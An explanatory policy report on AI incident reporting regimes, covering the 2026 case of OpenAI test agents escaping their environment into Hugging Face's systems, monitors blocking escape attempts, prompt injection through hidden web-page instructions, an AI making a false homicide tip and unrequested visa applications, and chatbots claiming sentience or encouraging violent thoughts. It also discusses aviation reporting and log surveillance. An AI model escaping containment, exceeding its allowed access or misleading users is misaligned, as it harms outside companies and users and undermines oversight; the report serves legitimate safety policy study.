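In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with safeguards too weak to contain its agents, which left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is close to the kind of event lawmakers had in mind when they wrote about losing control of a model. Yet according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

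The table compares the breach with the closest trigger in each set of rules, including the voluntary US guidance published that October.

| Rules | Closest trigger | Fit with the breach |
|---|---|---|
| California, and New York from 2027 | Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | Control was lost, but there was no known injury |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Deceiving the developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Breaking out is not necessarily deception, and the added risk is hard to show |
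| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Poor, because agents in a security test are not a high-risk system |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Good, if the Act covers the test at all |
| US guidance | Uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | Good, but nobody has to report |

California's officials seem to have read their law correctly. The same fault in the safeguards could have led to a far worse breach, and the law would have required a report only in that case. This makes sense for alerting emergency services but much less sense for learning how developers lose control of agents, because a harmless escape can expose the same weakness as a deadly one.

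OpenAI notified the authorities, but the EU's AI Act may not have required it to. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI could argue that it was running a laboratory test, and a regulator could answer that the test stopped being one when the agents reached another company's servers. The Act's drafters probably did not foresee a laboratory test accidentally reaching real systems. OpenAI may have notified the authorities because it thought it had to, or because it judged that silence would look worse.

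None of the binding rules cover minor incidents. Anthropic's false homicide tip and its 20 visa applications injured nobody, damaged no infrastructure and did not involve a high-risk system, so no law required Anthropic to tell the public about either.

### What Washington has asked for

Federal officials responded to that autumn's disclosures with a demand and a set of voluntary practices. In early October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building the reporting process. Until that process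 defines what triggers a report, what form it takes and when it is due, companies can only guess which incidents they must disclose immediately.

NIST, NSA and CISA published the voluntary practices the day after Michael's appointment, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The ten practices range from limiting an agent's network access to notifying the government and informing the public. They include a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer, which would help an organisation that suspects an AI agent is behind strange activity on its website.

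The guidance defines a control near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident without becoming one. An event would seem to qualify if an agent found an open route out of its test environment but a monitor stopped it before it left. This definition covers more than any of the binding AI laws. But the guidance leaves severity scores for future work, and each organisation is expected to set its own criteria until then, so two developers could classify the same escape differently.

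The definition is also hard to apply because it depends on the cause. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and the result is not primarily a control incident. The distinction is useful for engineers, since an attack and a spontaneous escape need different repairs, but it can delay reporting because a developer may need weeks of log analysis to find out which one occurred. A rule requiring notice of any unexplained boundary crossing, with classification left until later, would avoid the delay.

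Congress may replace the state laws before anyone has much experience with them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyses the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would override the incident reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois and put federal duties in their place. According to the post, nothing in the bill makes the override depend on those duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override could survive and leave no state or federal reporting rule.

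### How wide the duty should be

GovAI argues for wider reporting duties partly on the grounds that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from developers, a breached company, independent researchers and government testers. None of the incidents came to light through a mandatory report, although several jurisdictions already required them. This evidence is limited because California keeps its reports confidential and the EU does not have to publish those it receives, so reports could exist without the public knowing. The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence for GovAI's case, because officials confirmed that California did not require a report.

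GovAI recommends extending the duties to near misses and to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases, specifying which data developers must preserve, and making it easier to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. The EU received a notification about Hugging Face, but its rules do not require an outside investigation or make OpenAI share what it learned with competitors running similar tests.

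Dixon and Frase argued earlier for mandatory reporting, based on experience in other industries. They found that relying on voluntary reports in American healthcare led to missing incidents and to data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved towards mandates after relying on voluntary standards. Dixon and Frase propose a common national framework that combines mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, because each kind misses things that the others catch. They think a separate system in each state would repeat healthcare's problem of inconsistent records.

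The usual objection to a low threshold is that authorities would receive too many trivial reports. In its draft guidance, the Commission defends its narrow reading of Article 73 on the ground that, without a filter, authorities would receive information about incidents "that do not require any action or awareness". The number of reports could be large. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts in its 2026 review, and if one in every 100,000 had contained a reportable near miss, that company alone would have filed about 4,800 reports. Authorities may not be ready for this, since the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because of delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce them.

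Under the vehicle order, NHTSA takes urgent reports of serious crashes one by one and reports of lesser crashes of automated vehicles in a monthly batch. AI developers could likewise send immediate notice when an agent reaches an outside system, and a periodic table of the escapes that their controls stopped. The table would need only a few fields for each event, and the authority would not have to open a case file for every row. This would not work for harms that take judgement to recognise, such as a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user, but it could suit escapes from test environments because software can count them from logs.

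Another objection is that reporting costs companies money, and governments take this seriously. The EU presented its 2026 amendment as simplification, and NHTSA's 2025 changes removed some reports. For the largest developers, filing probably costs little compared with the monitoring they already do. But a small company that puts a high-risk system on the market has far less capacity to carry out a root cause analysis.

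Vague triggers make the burden worse, because they lead cautious companies to report everything and let bold ones report nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that "critical safety incident" may be hard to define. It cites the US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after it passed.

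Legal exposure is harder to reduce through the design of the reporting rules. A wider reporting duty would put more candid admissions on file, where plaintiffs could use them. Companies can respond by reporting late, redacting details or describing events as vaguely as the law allows, and the vehicle data contain examples of each. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for early and candid reports. Without some protection, lowering the reporting threshold might bring in many more reports that are much less informative.

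Even a low threshold would miss incidents that the developer cannot see. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for defining its scope by the resources used to train a model. They argue that autonomy, the tools an agent can use and the setting it works in would be better guides to risk. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Once somebody downloads an open model, its developer can no longer see what it does and so cannot report incidents. Matias and Zhang would extend the duty to report along the whole supply chain, including the companies that build agents from these models and those that use the agents. They would also make reporting less burdensome, because under the present law some of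 those best placed to notice an incident have reasons to avoid recording it.

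## Confidential reports and near misses

US aviation has spent 50 years trying to remove people's reasons for keeping quiet about mistakes. Pilots and other aviation workers can report what went wrong to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and in return the government keeps their names secret and waives some penalties. Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that people who propose voluntary reporting for AI commonly use ASRS as their model.

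NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots. But airlines had no way to share such warnings with each other, according to *ASRS*, a NASA paper on confidential reporting.

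### How the aviation system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that the aviation community had misgivings about giving such sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has received them since April 1976.

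Anyone may file a report, including controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes a report from a private pilot who called air traffic control at least four times while flying up the California coast and got no answer. The pilot tried to pass below the controlled airspace around Monterey, turned to follow the shoreline and spent about a minute inside it. The pilot admitted the mistake and added that radio reception on that stretch of coast had been poor for years, which the FAA could not have learned from a radar track.

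NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles each report. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They may phone the reporter, whose name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything else that could identify the people involved, combine reports about the same event and destroy the originals. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them also work for the FAA or an airline.

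The legal protection has two parts, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone. Second, if the FAA learns of the same event from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
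- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

Neither part covers accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names still attached.

When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can correct it. In 2023, for example, NASA issued an alert about a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at the Gipper navigation beacon. The FAA found that its chart for pilots and its chart for controllers showed different directions for the pattern, so a pilot could have turned the opposite way from what the controller expected. It said it expected to correct the charts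 by that October.

NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026 and issued 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976. Most reports now come through airlines, which forward copies of what their staff have already reported to them. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, projected that 85% of that year's aviation reports would arrive this way and put the cost of processing at about $3 million a year.

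### Why the counts do not measure frequency

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives roughly 30 times as many. Reports have increased because there are more people to report and electronic forwarding has made reporting much easier, not because flying has become 30 times as dangerous. Reporting propensity, the chance that someone reports an incident that has happened, also differs between groups. The FAA notes that some people have never heard of the system, that motivation to report varies across the industry, and that the decision can depend on how severe an event seemed.

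Offering protection to pilots who report within 10 days of breaking a rule probably skews the sample toward rule violations, since a pilot who notices a badly lit runway gains nothing personally by reporting it. The details are also uncertain because NASA does not investigate most reports. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure.

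The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS to determine trends or the distribution of events, and recommends it for finding hazards. Researchers could instead estimate how often something happens by surveying a random sample of pilots. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that selecting a sample with known probability allows statistical inference, including margins of error. Voluntary reports don't allow this, even in large numbers.

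### What near misses add to accidents

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they give investigators more to study. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Near misses can occur early enough for a warning to prevent an accident, as the United crew's did. People can also discuss them more freely because there is no victim to compensate, and everyone involved is usually alive to explain what they were thinking.

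Using near misses to prevent disasters assumes that the two have similar causes, which safety researchers have disputed for decades. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, is a well-known counterexample, although the evidence from it is about minor injuries rather than near misses. An independent panel found that BP had treated its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. But preventing falls and cuts does little to prevent explosions. A company that counted the wrong kind of near misses could be misled in the same way.

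There is also evidence that near misses and accidents share causes. In a 2004 paper, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared near misses, damage and injuries on British railways. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in how often they appeared at the three levels of severity.

The collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025 supports both sides. An Army helicopter hit an airliner, killing 67 people. The Associated Press's *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision* describes scores of earlier reports in the ASRS database about near misses and crowded skies around Washington. In May 2024, a helicopter had passed 300 feet below an airliner. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a summary of the official investigation, found that the helicopter route ran directly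 beneath an approach path without adequate safeguards. That hazard was present in the near misses too. But the crash also involved blocked radio messages, an overloaded control tower and a collision warning system that could not issue its strongest alerts at low altitude.

A near miss can reveal a hazard without revealing how the last defences will fail, because something worked or the people involved were lucky. Similarly, records of escape attempts that a monitor blocked would show what AI agents try to do, but not which attempts the monitor cannot detect.

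The Washington case also shows that collecting reports is not enough to prevent accidents. The FAA had data on repeated close encounters and did not act in time. The NTSB cited the failure to review available data as part of the probable cause. NASA can send alerts but cannot require a response.

### Who reports AI flaws, and what they risk

The obvious people to report AI incidents are users, outside researchers and employees. Users see the most incidents but may not know where to report them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Someone harmed by a chatbot would probably complain to the company that runs the app, even if another developer made the model. China requires AI providers to give users a way to report problems. Elsewhere, some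 developers have no channel for reporting harm, and existing forms do not always have a place to describe it.

Outside researchers who deliberately look for flaws can breach a company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that developers often claimed to support independent research without stating which tests they allowed. A researcher could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You". In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a guarantee that good-faith testing would not lead to bans or legal action.

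*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supported a safe harbour for researchers and compared it with the protection that cybersecurity testers already receive. It also pointed out that the same flaw often affects several developers, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat many. Someone therefore has to pass reports on to other affected companies. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect researchers, and a centre to coordinate reports. No US law appears to guarantee either the safe harbour or the coordination, so researchers still depend on what each company chooses to allow.

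Employees can see flaws that never reach the public, but they risk more by reporting them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation and 13% received death threats. These cases are probably unusually dramatic, so the figures may not apply to routine safety reports. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that staff who have signed confidentiality agreements may also fear that talking to an outside reviewer would breach their contracts.

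California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a concern with reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken that law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Both laws are of limited use for near misses. An engineer who reported Claude's false homicide tip would probably get no protection under SB 53, because the tip was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

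Broader protection has been proposed but not adopted. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the country. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider covering risks that violate a company's safety policy but no law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a "substantial and specific danger" may be hard to prove when experts disagree about the risks of AI. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That test would suit near misses better, because the reporter would not have to show how dangerous the event was.

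### Whether the aviation bargain transfers

The FAA controls pilots' licences, so it can encourage them to report incidents by offering to waive penalties. AI engineers have no such licence, and they fear being fired or sued by their employer. A regulator cannot waive those risks, although a legislature can restrict both. Their companies fear private lawsuits and a falling share price, and a waiver like the FAA's would not help with either because it covers only the agency's own penalties.

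Pilots also face the dangers they report, so getting a confusing chart corrected may save their own lives. The people who build a chatbot are rarely the ones it harms. But personal danger is not enough to make such a system work. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, whose crews also risk their lives, and Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Railway workers are protected only if their employer signs an agreement with the regulator, whereas the FAA protects pilots whether or not their airline approves. If an AI incident reporting system depended on each developer's consent, it could well have similarly few participants.

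Anonymity would also be harder to provide. There are thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of companies building the most advanced models, so a detailed account of an agent's escape might identify the company and perhaps the team. Until 1995, ASRS removed even the make and model of aircraft from its database. Removing the name of an AI model would protect the reporter, but other users of that model could not tell that the warning applied to them. Wei and Heim add that competition makes developers reluctant to share technical details, and that AI workers have almost no unions, whereas aviation unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

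These differences make the bargain harder to copy but do not rule it out. Nor does the bargain have to let companies escape liability by reporting what they did, because a law can limit how a report is used without protecting the conduct it describes. Suppose OpenAI had sent a confidential report explaining why its safeguards failed before the Hugging Face breach. A law could stop plaintiffs from using that report in court, so that OpenAI would lose nothing by being candid, while leaving Hugging Face free to sue on the evidence of its own server logs.

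This works less well if the developer holds all the evidence. If only a company's chat logs showed that its model had given thousands of people dangerous medical advice, the report might be the victims' only way of finding out. A ban like the FAA's on using information derived from the report could then shield the conduct as well as the report. ASRS limits this problem by excluding accidents and leaving other reporting duties in place. An AI version could accept only near misses and honest mistakes, and leave harm to mandatory reports and the courts.

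A confidential reporting system for AI would also need to be separate from any system for punishing companies. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* proposes paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties their evidence brings in. That could help expose deliberate wrongdoing, but engineers would be less willing to describe their own mistakes to an office that pays their colleagues for evidence against the company. Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. Bills in Congress have proposed voluntary AI reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, like NASA, is not a regulator.

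## Searching usage records and health records for unreported harm

Every reporting system described so far is passive, meaning it depends on somebody noticing an incident and reporting it. Active surveillance means searching existing records for harm, whether or not anyone reported it. For AI, the largest such records are developers' logs of what users typed and how the model answered. Medical notes, surveys and chat logs that users donate to researchers cover some of what those logs leave out.

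Active surveillance matters most for harms that people keep private. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and only six of those 12 were about an individual person. Yet judging by OpenAI's logs, more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of planning or intending suicide. Most of those conversations may involve no failure by the chatbot, but researchers cannot count the failures using a database built from news stories.

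### Inside a developer's logs

A developer whose staff read a random sample of conversations gets a fair picture of ordinary use but finds few rare events. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five. Developers therefore rely on classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a particular problem, to choose which conversations staff should read.

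Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of these programs. Fast classifiers screen messages as users send them, and slower classifiers that use more computing power re-examine the flagged messages. Other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that are hard to spot in real time.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. It may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if the teenager seems to be in acute distress.

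Each stage can fail. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI concedes that some content got past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the notifications to parents had not worked. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* notes that outsiders do not know how often the alerts fail, how long they take to arrive or how many families have linked their accounts.

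Even good monitoring leaves many incidents for people to find. In the study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. These were production incidents, meaning faults in a running service, and engineers can define many such faults in advance, for example as a rise in error messages. Monitors would probably be worse at detecting harm to users, which is much harder to define. The percentage also leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. In March 2025, OpenAI's executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Users who saw nothing odd in similar conversations would probably not have written.

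### Summaries that hide the conversations

A classifier finds only the kind of problem it was built to find. Anthropic developed Clio to look for other problems without having staff read people's chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a further check removes any whose description still contains private information. Analysts browse the remaining groups instead of the conversations.

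Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics were known. Running it costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Grouping similar chats can expose abuse that is invisible in any single chat. Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, spread over many accounts. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. For safety searches like this one, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check that it uses in its published usage studies, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

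Clio can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (the correlation was 0.71), but the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method assumes Claude's ratings are correct, so it cannot reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifiers both make.

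Anthropic has since used similar methods to study possible harm to users. One analysis, cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), estimated that 2.9% of Claude conversations involve emotional support, advice or companionship. Another, from January 2026, examined about 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. It could not establish how often distortion actually occurred, because the text of a chat rarely shows whether the user went on to believe or do anything differently.

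Clio has other limitations, most of which Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. It finds patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single disastrous one. The published results exclude business customers, and Anthropic has agreed not to retain data from some organisations. A hiring tool built on Claude could reject applicants unfairly for months without affecting the published figures. Clio's privacy protections also have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information could be extracted from the summaries.

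### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal intent

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known figures from a developer's logs. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

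OpenAI based the estimates on written guides to what counts as a sign of each problem. Outside mental health experts reviewed the guides, and OpenAI then estimated how much of ChatGPT's traffic matched them. The 0.15% figure counts only users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% figure counts messages and also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without any plan.

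OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the results a lot, and that its estimates "may change materially". It added in a footnote that detecting a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. But it did not publish how many real cases its system misses or how many of its flags are wrong. It also did not say whether it had corrected the 0.15% for these errors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the true figure is higher or lower.

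OpenAI does not seem to have updated the estimate since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures. If the share was still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. In October 2026 the company reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Time spent is a weak indicator of distress. OpenAI also regularly publishes aggregated usage data, which *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses to track where and how often people use the product.

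### Why most flags can be wrong

An invented example shows why the missing error rates matter. Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's 1,000,000 users, or 1,500 people, are planning or intending suicide. A classifier flags 90% of the people who are at risk (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of those who are not (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
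| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, or about 12%. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of people who are not at risk, but that group is so large that the false flags far outnumber the correct ones. Counting every flag as a real case would give a prevalence of 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure.

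If the error rates are known, the true figure can be recovered. With nobody at risk, the classifier would flag 1% of a million users, or 10,000 people. It actually flagged 1,335 more than that. Each person at risk adds 0.89 to the expected number of flags, because the chance of a flag is 90% for them and 1% for anyone else. Dividing 1,335 by 0.89 gives 1,500 people, or 0.15%. As a formula:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

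The calculation is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the developer believed it was 99% but it was really 99.1%, the formula would give 0.04% instead of 0.15%. If it was really 98.9%, the formula would give 0.26%. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, the developer would have to hand-check roughly 38,000 users who are not at risk.

A cheaper method is to check a random sample of the flags. If reviewers read 1,000 flags and find that about 119 are correct, the developer can multiply the total of 11,335 flags by that share, then divide by the sensitivity to account for missed cases. This again gives about 1,500 people, with a margin of error of roughly 250 either way from sampling the flags.

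Sensitivity is harder to check because the 150 missed people are among 988,665 unflagged users, or about one in 6,600. Reading the chats of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would probably find only one or two of them. Reviewing users who scored just below the flagging threshold makes more sense, although it can miss people whose distress looks nothing like what the classifier learned to recognise.

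Counts of flagged users also depend on how many messages each person sends, because heavy users have more chances to be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000 and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag that week. An increase in messages per person could therefore raise the number of users flagged even if nobody's mental health had changed.

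### How much depends on the definition

In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Just 0.21% of conversations qualified when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, but 4.90%, 23 times as many, qualified when they counted any conversation that touched on mental health. Two companies whose users behaved identically could therefore publish figures that far apart if they used different definitions.

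McBain and colleagues did publish error rates. In a sample of 370 conversations that people had also labelled, the classifier's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 95%. At that specificity, it would wrongly flag about 5% of the collection even if none of the conversations were about mental health. It flagged 4.90%, so the formula above gives a prevalence just below zero.

That is impossible, so the error rates must not fit the full collection. One reason may be that 370 conversations are too few to measure specificity precisely, since the result could easily be off by two percentage points. The definitions or the mix of conversations may also have differed between the test sample and the full collection, because the published rates imply that the classifier flagged more than a tenth of the test sample. The study's finding about definitions still stands, but its range for the 4.90% figure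 (4.84% to 4.95%) covers only chance variation in sampling, not classifier mistakes.

WildChat is also an unusual sample. Its users agreed to make their chats public, and people in serious distress may be less willing to do that. Tamkin and colleagues also found that it contains many requests for image-generation prompts. McBain and colleagues recommend that future studies report crises, clinical questions and general emotional conversations separately. If developers used the same three categories, their figures would at least be comparable.

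### The precedent from medicines

Drug regulators faced a similar problem with side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long relied on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. In 2007 Congress told it to build a system for searching health records as well, which became known as Sentinel. Insurers and health systems convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. The FDA sends them all the same program to run, and they send back mainly counts and summaries instead of patients' files.

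The blood thinner dabigatran was an early test of searching health records for harm. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, far more than for warfarin, the older drug that dabigatran was meant to replace. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report it. When the FDA searched health records with Sentinel's pilot system, it found that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. That search did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients did adjust for them, and found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut.

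Sentinel can make such comparisons because the same set of records shows both the exposure and the harm. A pharmacy claim shows that a patient received the drug, and a hospital claim shows the bleed. No insurer has a billing code for using a chatbot, and a developer's logs do not include diagnoses. Sentinel would therefore be easiest to copy for questions that researchers can answer from the logs alone. Developers could each run an agreed search on their own logs and return only the counts, although outsiders generally have no right to demand this.

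### What psychiatrists wrote down

Researchers at Aarhus University searched medical records for harm linked to chatbots. The records held more than 10.7 million notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT suggested, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them read each of these notes independently and then resolved any disagreements.

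The researchers judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with a harmful effect from chatbot use. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their illness or to feel less lonely.

The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total. OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence, and the Danish figure is not a prevalence. A patient entered the study only if chatbots came up and staff wrote it down, and the services did not routinely ask. Only 0.23% of the patients had notes that mentioned chatbots, whereas 24% of American adults in a survey that Moore and colleagues cite said they had used chatbots for mental health. The populations differ, but most of the Danish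 patients' chatbot use probably went unrecorded.

Such notes became more frequent over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff and suspects that many more cases went undetected (Aarhus University, *New research*). Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the results support the hypothesis that chatbots can harm people with mental illness. The results do not prove it, because the notes contain no evidence of how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

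There seems to be no larger study of the same kind yet. The closest may be *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, published in October 2026, which examines chatbot use among people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. It notes that surveys of the general population and of chatbot users put use for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%, but that there are hardly any estimates for patients. A case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, suggests that clinicians consider asking patients which models they use, for what, how often and with what effect on their lives. If clinics did this routinely, a future search of their notes would depend much less on chance. Recorded cases would also jump, even if chatbots had not become more harmful.

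### Donated conversations and surveys

Medical notes usually contain little about what the chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues collected complete chat logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers defined 28 behaviours and had a language model label each message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

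The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. This could mean that such messages keep people talking, or that chatbots' safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

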